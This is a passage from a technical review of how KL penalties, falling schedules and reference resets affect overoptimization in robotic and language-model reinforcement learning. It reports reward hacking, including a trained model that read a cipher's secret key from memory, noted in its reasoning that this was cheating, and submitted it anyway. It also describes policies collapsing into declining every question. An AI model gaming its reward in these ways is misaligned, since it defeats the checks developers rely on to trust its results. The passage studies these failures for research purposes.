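| Half-cheetah, medium and expert mixed | 91.5 | not run | 63.0 |

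In the first four rows, two runs with the same final α can end with very different scores. Longer training does not explain the gain, since training longer at α = 0.4 raised the hopper's score on the medium data only to 62.5. Beeson and Montana attribute the difference to the critic, which first learns accurate values close to the data and can then generalize a little further out. The early restraint therefore improved the proxy itself. When they let the critic keep learning during the second stage, the walker's score on medium data fell to 48.8.

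In the last two rows, the same release lowered the score. This happened on three of the twelve datasets. Milder releases also scored worse than no release on those three, so Beeson and Montana left α at 0.4 for them. They could make that choice because they could measure the true return in the simulator.

During practice after offline training, the critic resumed learning and α was multiplied by a constant factor at each of 245,000 steps, falling from 0.4 to 0.2. The score of the hopper trained on medium data rose from 56.6 to 93.7, and most runs had few sudden drops. No run kept α constant during practice, so it is unclear how much the decay contributed.

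Zhao and colleagues did compare constant weights during practice. Setting α to zero worked well for a hopper trained on random data but made hoppers trained on better data collapse at once. Keeping it at 0.4 prevented the collapse and made learning very slow. They replaced the fixed schedule with a rule that changes α after every episode:

$$\Delta\alpha = K_P\,(R_{\mathrm{avg}}-R_{\mathrm{target}})+K_D\,\max(0,\;R_{\mathrm{avg}}-R_{\mathrm{current}})$$

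R_current is the latest return, R_avg is its moving average, and R_target is a goal of 1.05 on a scale where an expert scores 1. K_P and K_D are positive constants, and α stays between 0 and 0.4. The first term loosens the constraint while the agent is below the goal, and the second tightens it after a sudden drop. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the latest return is 0.2, α changes by −0.55K_P + 0.3K_D, so it rises only if K_D is more than about 1.8 times K_P.

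This rule matched or beat the best constant weight on ten of twelve tasks and was slightly worse on the other two, even though Zhao and colleagues had picked the constant separately for each dataset. On four robot-hand tasks, the same agent collapsed immediately without the imitation term but did not collapse with it. However, the rule requires measuring true return after every episode. If a developer used a learned reward's score instead, reward hacking would look like progress towards the goal, and the second term would never respond to it.

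A single weight also applies equally to every state, even though the data may cover some states far better than others. In *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a network to set a separate weight for each state, then lowered all the weights linearly to zero during practice. After 250,000 steps, their version of TD3+BC scored a total of 1,219 on twelve locomotion datasets, compared with 1,065 for the original. The totals before practice were 1,117 and 1,001, so only about a quarter of the final lead arose while the weights were falling.

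### Moving the reference instead

Another way to release a policy is to keep the penalty's weight constant and move the reference. Hu and colleagues start from the behavior policy and repeat

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

where τ is the weight on the penalty. This is a reference reset in every round, so pressure accumulates as described earlier, except that each round uses a new critic. For problems small enough to list every state and action, they prove that the method approaches the best policy that uses only actions found in the data. After t rounds the shortfall is at most

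$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{t}}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. The proof relies on exact updates, which never give probability to an action that the behavior policy never takes.

Neural networks break that condition, and the method performed poorly with them. Each update is slightly wrong, and the next round uses the updated policy as its reference, so the policy drifts away from the data. Hu and colleagues fixed this by dividing the penalty between the recent policy and the behavior policy, usually giving the recent one 50% or 70% of the weight. Across fifteen locomotion datasets, this version averaged about 80 points, compared with about 68 for TD3+BC. With 10% of the weight on the recent policy, performance improved quickly but levelled off too low, and with 90% the final policy sometimes performed poorly. The language models in He and colleagues' work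 also needed some weight on the original reference.

*Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* also uses a moving reference during practice, on the grounds that staying near old data makes learning too slow. PROTO (Li et al., 2023) combines the two forms of release by using a slowly updated copy of the current policy as its reference and reducing the weight on the penalty over time.

### ANCHOR: a KL penalty that falls to zero

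The closest robotic counterpart to a rising schedule for language models is a method that Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, designed for agents that no longer have their original data when they begin to practise. The agent keeps its pretrained policy π_off as a fixed reference and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_t(s,a)\big]-\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{off}}\big),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0\,\max\!\Big(1-\frac{t}{T_{\mathrm{KL}}},\,0\Big)$$

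For a fixed critic, the best policy is the tilted policy derived earlier, with Q in place of the reward. Depending on the task, the coefficient β starts between 0.2 and 1 and falls linearly to zero over 40,000 to 160,000 steps. Practice then continues without a KL penalty up to 400,000 steps. Pretraining uses conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains the critic to give the policy's own actions lower values than recorded ones. On some tasks, ANCHOR keeps a small part of that correction during practice.

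Two lemmas explain the design. The first concerns the critic's average error e, with its values limited to ±Q_max. If the policy stays within δ_t nats of the pretrained policy, then

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}[e]\Big|\;\le\;2\,Q_{\max}\,C\sqrt{\delta_t/2}$$

A critic that is accurate for the pretrained policy therefore stays fairly accurate for policies close to it. The constant C reflects the assumption that small changes in the policy cause proportionally small changes in which states it visits. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. With C = 1, this bound also becomes uninformative at 2 nats.

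The second lemma limits regret, the total shortfall from the best policy, over T₁ steps with the penalty and T₂ steps without it:

$$\mathrm{Regret}\;\le\;T_1\,\Delta_{\mathrm{off}}+\frac{A_{\max}C}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t/2}+\mathrm{Regret}_{\mathrm{free}}(T_2)$$

Δ_off is how far the pretrained policy falls short of the best one, and A_max is the largest advantage of any action under the pretrained policy. The three terms are the loss from staying near an imperfect policy, the possible loss from drifting away from it, and the regret after release. A weak pretrained policy makes the first term large, which favours early release. The lemma gives little guidance on the shape of the schedule, because it accounts for the possible losses from departures in the first phase but not the gains. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within any particular δ_t.

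Cho and colleagues tested ANCHOR with five random seeds on six simulated tasks. A four-legged robot crosses a maze in two of them, a robot arm operates kitchen appliances in two, and a robot hand opens a door or turns a pen in the others. WSRL, which collects some experience with the frozen policy and then trains without a KL penalty, had the highest average final success rate among the competing methods. The table gives success rates and early drops, measured in percentage points from each method's starting rate to its lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

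| Task | ANCHOR at start | Early drop, ANCHOR | Early drop, WSRL | Final, ANCHOR | Final, WSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, diverse data | 33% | 10 | 7 | 97% | 68% |
| Maze, play data | 29% | 11 | 20 | 96% | 95% |
| Kitchen, partial | 70% | 6 | 68 | 100% | 93% |
| Kitchen, mixed | 47% | 3 | 42 | 81% | 72% |
| Door | 26% | 26 | 31 | 100% | 80% |
| Pen | 69% | 14 | 52 | 100% | 97% |
| Mean | 46% | 12 | 37 | 96% | 84% |

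The improvement in early stability is large, especially on the kitchen and pen tasks, but some of the kitchen drops came later. ANCHOR's largest drop on the partial task is 6 points early in training and 15 over the whole run. On the mixed task, it is 3 points early and 22 over the whole run. WSRL's largest drops are the same over both periods. On these tasks β reached zero at 160,000 steps, so ANCHOR's additional decline came when the penalty was already weak or gone.

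The difference in final success is harder to attribute to the schedule, because Cho and colleagues chose the best of 18 settings for each task, while the competing methods mostly kept their published settings. But moderate changes to β₀ and T_KL made little difference to final success, so tuning is less likely to explain the whole gap.

They tested the effect of the schedule by comparing a falling β with a constant β and with no KL penalty on three tasks. Without the penalty, performance collapsed early on all three. A constant penalty reduced the collapse but limited later improvement, most clearly on the maze with play data and the mixed kitchen task. They report this comparison only as learning curves. In a related experiment on the mixed kitchen task, the early drop was 57 points without the KL penalty and 3 points with a falling penalty, with the same critic schedule.

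They report final results for behavior cloning controls with both constant and falling weights. In these controls, the penalty pulls the policy towards recorded actions rather than towards the pretrained policy, with a weight of 1 or 10.

| Penalty | Kitchen (partial), early drop | Kitchen (partial), final | Pen, early drop | Pen, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, constant 1 | 68 | 96% | 57 | 97% |
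| Cloning, 1 falling to 0 | 69 | 99% | 62 | 95% |
| Cloning, constant 10 | 22 | 57% | 7 | 93% |
| Cloning, 10 falling to 0 | 11 | 99% | 15 | 98% |
| ANCHOR | 6 | 100% | 14 | 100% |

On the kitchen task, a falling weight gave much higher final success than a constant weight of 10. A constant weight of 1 collapsed early in training but ended almost as well as the falling schedules on both tasks. These results support raising optimization pressure gradually, mainly as a way to keep training stable without the lower final success that a strong constant constraint can cause. They are weak evidence that this reaches a better final policy than a well-chosen constant weight. The cloning runs also used the old data and a different schedule for the critic, so they are a less controlled comparison with ANCHOR. On the maze with play data, starting the falling weight at 10 instead of 1 made the early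 drop worse and lowered final success.

Cho and colleagues also tested a moving reference by adapting PROTO to their setting. The reference moved 0.005% of the way towards the current policy at each update. On the maze with play data, this method reached 97% with an early drop of 7 points, close to ANCHOR's results. On the pen task, it reached 95%, but with a drop of 46 points. The two methods may have used different critic settings, so ANCHOR's fixed reference isn't necessarily what helped.

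### When the anchor does not help

ANCHOR's benefit depends on how good the pretrained policy is. Cho and colleagues started from better and worse versions of the policy on the pen and mixed kitchen tasks. The KL penalty greatly reduced the early drop in success rate for the better versions but made much less difference for the worse ones, partly because a policy that succeeds 10% of the time can't lose more than 10 percentage points. On the door task, every method's success rate fell to zero at some point during the run.

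On a task where the hand must pick up and move an object, pretraining produced almost no successes, and no method made progress. On a larger maze, ANCHOR ended below its starting level even when β fell throughout the run. Keeping both the KL penalty and the critic's correction constant gave higher average success there, but no significant improvement at the end. Staying close to the pretrained policy did not help the robot find routes that this policy had never taken.

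Results with other training methods were mixed. Adding the falling penalty to IQL, which learns values only from actions in its data, reduced the early drop but did not improve final success. For policies too complex to compute an exact KL, Cho and colleagues penalized the distance between actions instead, using the same schedule on four more tasks. Final success rose from 25% to 92% on a humanoid maze and from 8% to 40% on a football task, and did not change on the other two. The penalty slightly increased the early drop on the football task, so a gain in final performance doesn't always come from preventing a collapse.

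### How far the results carry over to learned rewards

The main difference from training against a learned reward is that the environment in these tasks supplies the true reward, and only the critic's forecast of it is wrong. Suppose the critic overrates an action by 10 points, and each trial removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 trials the overestimate is about one point, and the policy has less reason to choose the action. A frozen reward model that overrates a response by 10 points does so on every trial, and each trial makes the response more common. Loosening the constraint as the critic improves makes sense because the critic is becoming more reliable, but a learned reward becomes more reliable only if developers update it.

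Beeson and Montana's second stage is the closest match to training against a frozen reward model, because they loosened the constraint on the policy while keeping the critic fixed. True performance improved on nine datasets and fell on three, much as it rises before the peak in Gao and colleagues' curve and falls after it. Their strongest evidence for a schedule is that early restraint produced a better critic. That benefit doesn't carry over to a reward model that developers fit and freeze before training, since it stays the same whatever schedule the policy follows.

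Early collapse is also a different failure from reward hacking. When a robot's performance collapses, its measured return falls at once, so developers can see the problem, and further practice often repairs it. During reward hacking, the measured reward keeps rising, and further training usually makes the problem worse. It also isn't clear that collapse comes from exploiting the critic's errors. Cho and colleagues counted the states where the critic scored the current policy's action above the pretrained policy's, but the critic from the end of the run scored it below. This count did not reliably track the collapses, and slowing the critic's changes did not reliably prevent them, though Cho and colleagues don't rule out that critic errors contribute.

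The timing of the risk also differs. A rising schedule protects the policy most at the start, when a pretrained robot is most likely to collapse. Overoptimization of a learned reward usually comes later, after the policy has moved far from the reference and the schedule has removed most of the restraint. The early protection of useful skills could carry over to language models, since their reference policies are usually competent. That would make training more stable, but it would not stop the model from exploiting an error in the reward once β is low.

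## How has the KL coefficient been set in language-model training?

In early work, a controller adjusted the KL coefficient, β, to keep the policy near a chosen KL divergence from the reference model. Later developers mostly used a small constant, and by 2026 many who trained on automatically checked rewards had dropped the penalty. Developers chose these settings mainly to make runs comparable, stable or fast. None of these recipes lowers β step by step to prevent reward hacking, so they offer little direct evidence about schedules that gradually increase optimization pressure.

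### Controllers with a KL target

To make runs with different random seeds comparable, Ziegler and colleagues used the KL controller described earlier. Its update rule measures the gap from the target as a fraction of the target:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

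Clipping keeps the error between −0.2 and 0.2, so with a gain of 0.1, β changes by at most 2% per update. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2), which is a small fraction of a whole run. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses in batches of 512 or 1,024, for a total of roughly 2,000 to 3,900 batches.

One of their experiments had a target of 8 nats. Suppose KL in such a run grew by a steady 0.08 nats per update.

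| Update | KL (nats) | Change in β | β relative to its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2% | 100% |
| 50 | 4 | −2% | 36% |
| 100 | 8 | none | 16% |
| 150 | 12 | +2% | 35% |
| 200 | 16 | +2% | 95% |

The controller enforces a fixed KL budget. For the first hundred updates β falls and the pressure on the proxy reward grows, as it would under a rising schedule. β is lowest when the policy reaches the target, and the controller raises it from then on. In a real run the growing penalty would slow the policy, and KL would settle near 8 nats, perhaps after overshooting. Because the controller responds only to KL, it would lower β in the same way even if the reward model had already become unreliable at 4 nats.

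In early work, Ziegler and colleagues tested their method on a known reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text is. Policies with a larger KL budget reached a higher reward but produced less natural text.

The paper that introduced PPO, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), already included an adaptive penalty. It doubled the KL coefficient β whenever an update moved the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halved it when the update moved the policy less than the target divided by 1.5. Distance was measured from the policy just before the update, so the rule limits how far the policy moves in each update but not over the whole run. Adapting β made little difference on seven simulated robot tasks. The best adaptive setting averaged 0.74 and the best constant β averaged 0.72, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and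 the best result scores 1. PPO's clipping rule averaged 0.82.

A controller can also react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with a controller starting at β = 0.05 began to lose reward midway through training, because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without any penalty reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. The reward in this comparison came from the reward model, so it doesn't measure which policy people would have preferred.

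*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes training against several learned judges of style, with a controller and starting KL coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. After training, the researchers still discarded every run with a final KL above 20, because in their experience such runs tended to hack the reward with repetitive text.

### What a small constant restrains

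Most developers later went back to a constant coefficient. Lambert notes that the developers of TRL, a popular training library, deleted its KL controller in a rewrite, and that open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, uses a constant β of 0.05. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a typical β range of 0.001 to 0.05 for training on human feedback.

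These values of β are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model so that its scores for the reference policy's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On that scale, a β of 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.05 standard deviations for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy.

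In GRPO, the reward's scale changes during training. GRPO usually divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt but doesn't divide the KL penalty, so the effective coefficient, in terms of the original reward, is β times that standard deviation. With a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is about 0.1 when the policy succeeds 1% of the time, 0.5 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.1 again at 99%, so the effective coefficient rises fivefold and then falls back as the policy masters the problem. With a learned reward, the effective coefficient falls whenever the scores for a prompt become more alike, which can happen simply because the responses become more alike. A developer who keeps β constant in GRPO may therefore be increasing optimization pressure without intending to.

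The usual GRPO penalty also restrains something different from what its name suggests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the weight that the penalty adds to each sampled token as β(π_ref/π − 1). If the policy has made a token more likely than the reference did, this weight lies between −β and 0, however large the increase. Under the penalty as Ziegler and colleagues defined it, the pull grows with the logarithm of the increase. Averaging the GRPO term over the policy's own samples gives

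$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1\right)\nabla\log\pi\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero. The right-hand side is the gradient for imitating the reference policy's outputs. It corresponds to a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies in the opposite order, and it mainly keeps the reference's behaviour from disappearing.

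The difference matters for rare exploits. Suppose each response is a single token, and a policy raises the probability of an exploit from one in a million to one half but otherwise behaves like the reference. KL(π‖π_ref) is then about 6.2 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is only about 0.7 nats, because the policy still gives every ordinary response half its probability under the reference. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.31 points in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

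A penalty in the usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref), may not stop a policy from learning to decline every question. *Abstention as an Action* studies models that lose points for wrong answers and may decline to answer. If the reference declines 10% of the time, a policy that always declines has a KL(π‖π_ref) of only log 10, or 2.3 nats. The penalty is then 0.12 points at β = 0.05 and 0.002 points at β = 0.001. According to the paper, preventing this collapse requires a coefficient above the typical range under realistic assumptions. Once the policy almost always declines, the gradients of the reward and the penalty both vanish, so the penalty doesn't pull the policy back. A penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) would grow without limit as the policy stopped answering.

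### Resetting the reference in long runs

A constant β eventually stops progress if the reference stays fixed. The survey reports that runs trained on automatically checked rewards stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL dominates the objective. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), a 2025 method for training reasoning models, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference. At each reset, it also restarts the optimizer, discarding the running averages of past gradients.

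*Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same recipe and gives several reasons for keeping a KL penalty. The penalty sustains entropy, the variety in the policy's outputs, better than the alternatives the researchers tried, and it keeps the policy from drifting far from a stable reference. The researchers also expect it to reduce overfitting to misleading reward signals, which is the reason most relevant to preventing reward hacking.

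Resets partly undo that last benefit. In the ideal case described earlier, a run at β = 0.001 with nine resets ends under the same pressure as a single stage at β = 0.0001. After each reset, the penalty also discourages the policy from unlearning what it has learned so far, including any exploit. This risk is small if the checker is accurate, but it could be large with a learned reward. Real runs depart from the ideal case, though, and only controlled comparisons can settle how resets affect true reward.

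### Training without a reference penalty

Developers of reasoning models often set β to zero. Lambert shows one such run, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about a million responses. The checked reward climbed steadily while KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern that Lambert considers healthy. The model may have avoided runaway drift because reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own outputs, which favours solutions close to the starting model. Lambert cites work that found this bias even without a KL penalty.

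*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large open-weight Chinese model, reports removing the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Training ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the program that generated it and the program that trains the model. This keeps numerical mismatches from distorting the updates, but it does not limit how far the policy can move from its starting point.

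Descriptions of Kimi, Moonshot AI's series of open-weight models, can seem to conflict because "KL penalty" may mean a penalty for departing from either a reference policy or the current policy. Lambert writes that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 contain no KL penalty and no reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a loss named after Kimi that does contain a term for departing from the current policy, π_t. For each sampled response, the loss is the squared difference between log(π/π_t)/η and r − b_t, where η is a step size, r is the response's reward and b_t is a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. The loss is zero when π equals π_t·exp(η(r − b_t)). Each round therefore tilts the current policy toward higher-reward responses, as KL-penalized training would if its reference were reset every round, with 1/η in place of β, so the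 term limits only how fast the policy changes during training.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, tested a KL penalty while training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on command-line tasks, with rewards from automatic tests. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, and the problem got worse when tasks took more than ten turns. A small penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered overall reward, so they set β to zero. They relied instead on DPPO's limit on each update, more samples per prompt and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. The final model solved 28.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, up from 16.1%.

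The evidence about the penalty is thin. Ivison and colleagues gave no figures for it, and a later version of their work leaves the comparison out. They also measured performance on a separate set of tasks every 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint, a safeguard that did not depend on the training reward. Training too far is acceptable if developers can recognise the run's best point and return to it.

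Lambert, a co-author of *Tmax*, attributes the change to a mismatch between the policy being trained and the one that produced the samples, which now destabilizes training before distance from the original model becomes a problem. The mismatch arises because a long task can take more than twenty turns, and the policy may change while a response is still in progress. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. When researchers trained small models from scratch with a rare, delayed reward, GRPO's error rose during training unless they added a KL penalty towards the policy that had just generated the samples.

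### Why checked rewards do not settle the question

These reasons all concern stability and speed, and they do not carry the same weight when the reward is learned. A sound test of a program is accurate however unusual the program is, so moving far from the reference model does not make the reward less accurate. A reward model's accuracy, however, depends on how closely a response resembles the data the reward model was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the risk of exploiting the reward model as the reason for the KL penalty when the reward is learned, and Lambert likewise considers checked rewards much less prone to overoptimization.

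A simple model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) illustrates the trade-off. It divides answers into good and bad, and ℓ is the log-odds of a bad one. A KL penalty applied only to this division changes ℓ at the rate −β(ℓ − ℓ_ref), so it always pulls the policy back towards the reference's share of bad answers. Suppose the reference gives bad answers half the time. If errors in the reward raise that share to 88%, the penalty pushes ℓ down at a rate of 2β. If training lowers the share to 12%, the penalty pushes ℓ up at the same rate. The penalty mostly hinders training with an accurate checker, because the policy is nearly always improving, but it may protect the true reward when the policy is optimized hard against a learned one.

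We therefore can't assume that the result in *Tmax* holds for learned rewards. A penalty that lowers a correct reward makes the model worse, but one that lowers a proxy reward may keep the model from exploiting the proxy's errors. In the earlier example with three answers, the policy at β = 1 had a much lower proxy reward than the policy at β = 1/3 but a much higher true reward. However, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL, so using a learned reward isn't enough to justify a penalty if developers have another reliable way to stop training in time.

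Checked rewards can also be poor proxies. Ivison and colleagues later had a language model examine the 14,601 tasks in their original dataset. It judged that 76% had tests too weak to confirm the work was complete, another 11% exposed the answer or the tests, and only 8% had no problem. The researchers tried the KL penalty before repairing the tasks, so some of the reward lost to the penalty may have come from exploits, though nobody has measured how much.

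In the later version of the work, a light check of the trained model's answers on Terminal-Bench 2.0 found two clear attempts at reward hacking. On one task, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but still submitted the answer. Both attempts scored zero, so they did not inflate the results, but they show that a model trained mainly on automatic tests can still attempt reward hacking.

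GLM-5 was also trained with learned rewards. After the stages for reasoning and agent tasks, a general stage trained qualities such as empathy and writing style, using a mixture of fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges. The developers considered the reward models more prone to reward hacking and the judges more robust but noisier, so they combined them to offset these weaknesses. They also added responses written by human experts to counter the verbose, formulaic style that models tend to develop. *GLM-5* does not mention a KL penalty in its account of this stage, and its reason for removing the penalty applies to the reasoning stage.

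Reward models enter only near the end of the sequence of stages, which still limits how long the model trains against them. A final stage then removes the task reward. The policy writes responses, and its training signal for each token is log(π_teacher/π), where the teacher is the finished model from an earlier stage. The average of this signal is −KL(π‖π_teacher), so this stage only trains the policy to move closer to its teachers. The developers use it to recover skills that later training had weakened, but if a teacher learned an exploit in its own stage, the policy will learn to imitate that as well.

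## What do direct comparisons of schedules and fixed coefficients show?

Researchers have rarely compared a rising schedule with constant pressure in otherwise identical runs. In the most relevant test, which used a learned reward and a separate gold model, lowering the penalty β step by step gave a higher gold reward than keeping it constant, but resetting the reference policy did better than either. Two experiments with automatically checked answers also favour a falling penalty, but one found only a tiny gain and the other had no constant penalty for comparison. In work on reshaping learned rewards, by contrast, training went better when pressure was strong at first and eased as the score rose.

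### Lowering β against a gold reward

Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, and first fine-tuned each on human-written summaries. Each fine-tuned model then generated pairs of summaries. The gold model, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward, labeled the better summary in each of 278,496 pairs. The researchers trained the proxy reward model on these labels, starting from the fine-tuned policy, so the proxy and the policy were the same size. They then trained the policy with a simplified form of GRPO, using eight summaries per prompt.

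For the smaller Pythia model, the runs with a fixed reference covered six constant values of β between 0.03 and 0.08. The runs with a reset every 200 steps covered five values between 0.2 and 0.4, a higher range to account for the pressure that accumulates across resets.

The schedule kept the original reference and used a coefficient of β/i in round i. With β = 0.3, the coefficient would reach 0.05 in the sixth round. If every round reached its optimum, this schedule would end at the same policy as a constant coefficient of 0.05, or as six rounds at 0.3 with the reference reset after each round.

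In practice, the schedule clearly improved on a constant β, and resets improved on the schedule. Ackermann and colleagues plot the schedule's result but don't give a win rate for it. In their plot of gold reward against KL from the starting model, no constant β in the sweep matched resets, so resets did more than change how far the policy moved.

The schedule's lead over a constant β is the best evidence so far that the timing of pressure can affect true performance, since the reward model, the reference and the theoretical end point were the same. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depended only on KL, although their runs never changed β partway. But the scheduled run may have done better simply because it did less optimization and ended nearer the peak. Over six rounds starting at 0.3, its β averages about 0.12, so it spends most of its time under much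 stronger restraint than a constant run at 0.05. The sweep of constants up to 0.08 makes this explanation less likely, since a larger constant would also reduce optimization, but only if the schedule was tested against the best constant.

The test also covers only one 1-billion-parameter model on one task, and Ackermann and colleagues do not say how many random seeds they used. In a side experiment on the same model and task, with one seed per setting, technical variants of another method scored from 49% to 58% at the same strength, so a gap of several points between two single runs could be chance.

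The form of the penalty may explain a little of the difference between resets and the schedule. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, using the standard estimate from the TRL library. As described earlier, this GRPO form acts like a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), while the equivalence between k rounds at β and one round at β/k holds for KL(π‖π_ref). If the reference gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 0 and 1, a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) brings the better answer to 88% either after two rounds at β = 1 with a reset or after one round at β = 1/2. A penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) brings it to 84% after the two rounds and 81% after the single one. Resets would therefore apply slightly more pressure than the schedule even with perfect optimization. This probably doesn't explain a large gap in gold reward, because the runs with and without resets reached similar proxy rewards.

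### How much resets helped

The comparison between resets and a constant β covers all four models. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones.

| Model | Imitation only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, constant β | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
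| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added about 16 points for Pythia 1B and Qwen 0.5B, 8 for Pythia 2.8B, and nothing for Qwen 1.5B. The gain shrinks as the constant-β result improves, which is consistent with resets mainly preventing damage from a poor proxy, though a model that already wins 82% of comparisons also has less room to improve. Resets made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose narrow peaks the policy could exploit.

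The advantage did not carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final policies. Ackermann and colleagues used the win rate on training prompts to tune the strength of each method and to stop each run early.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
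| Imitation only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Constant KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole pipeline, including imitation and the reward model, was run three times. The constant penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. The averages are 30.4% and 30.6%, a negligible difference compared with the spread between runs.

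Early stopping may explain part of this. If a developer can stop each run near its best point, a method that protects the policy later in training helps less. The runs were also short. The 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval.

### Do resets work by finding flat regions?

If exploits tend to be narrow peaks of the proxy reward, as Ackermann and colleagues argue, resets may work by leading training to flatter regions. To test this, they tracked three quantities in a Pythia 1B run with resets. The first was the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the proxy reward changes as the policy's weights change. The second was sharpness, measured as the largest fall in proxy reward across 32 random disturbances to the weights. The third was the proxy's accuracy, measured by its error in predicting the gold model's labels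 for pairs of the policy's current summaries.

The same pattern appeared in each round. After a reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the proxy's prediction error fell together. The next round began in a region where the proxy was more accurate.

On this account, a round has to continue well after the reward has stopped rising. Ackermann and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps with different reset intervals and found that longer rounds generally gave more gold reward at a given KL. They used an interval of 200 steps because 400 took too much computation. If the account is right, the shape of a KL schedule also matters, because training has time to settle when β falls in stages but not when it falls at every step.

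But the β/i schedule also lowered β in stages, so the flatness argument alone doesn't explain why it did worse than resets. Ackermann and colleagues also argue that a reset makes the penalty hold the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a smaller β around the original reference doesn't. This is plausible, although a reset also preserves any exploit the policy has already learned. Measuring sharpness in the scheduled run would help separate the two explanations.

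### Penalizing the gradient directly

A more direct test of the flatness account is to penalize steepness without any KL penalty or resets. Let φ be the policy's weights and g(φ) the gradient of the training loss, which is the negative of the average proxy reward. Gradient regularization replaces g(φ) in each update with

$$g(\phi)+\gamma\,\frac{g\big(\phi+\varepsilon\,g(\phi)\big)-g(\phi)}{\varepsilon}$$

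The fraction measures how much the gradient changes after a tiny step in the gradient's direction, with ε = 0.001. Adding it has approximately the same effect as adding γ/2 times the squared gradient norm to the loss, so a larger γ pushes training harder towards flat regions. Each update needs a second gradient, which raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds in one experiment. This increase was small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

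On AlpacaFarm this method had the highest win rate at every model size, averaging 32.6% over the three repeats at 1.5 billion parameters. Its advantage was larger when the reward model was less accurate, and resets did slightly better in the repeat with the most accurate reward model. In a separate experiment on summaries, the proxy predicted the gold model's choices on the policy's outputs better when γ was larger, and with strong regularization the prediction error fell below its value at the start of training. This is firmer evidence for the flatness account than the pattern in the resets run, because here the researchers changed steepness themselves.

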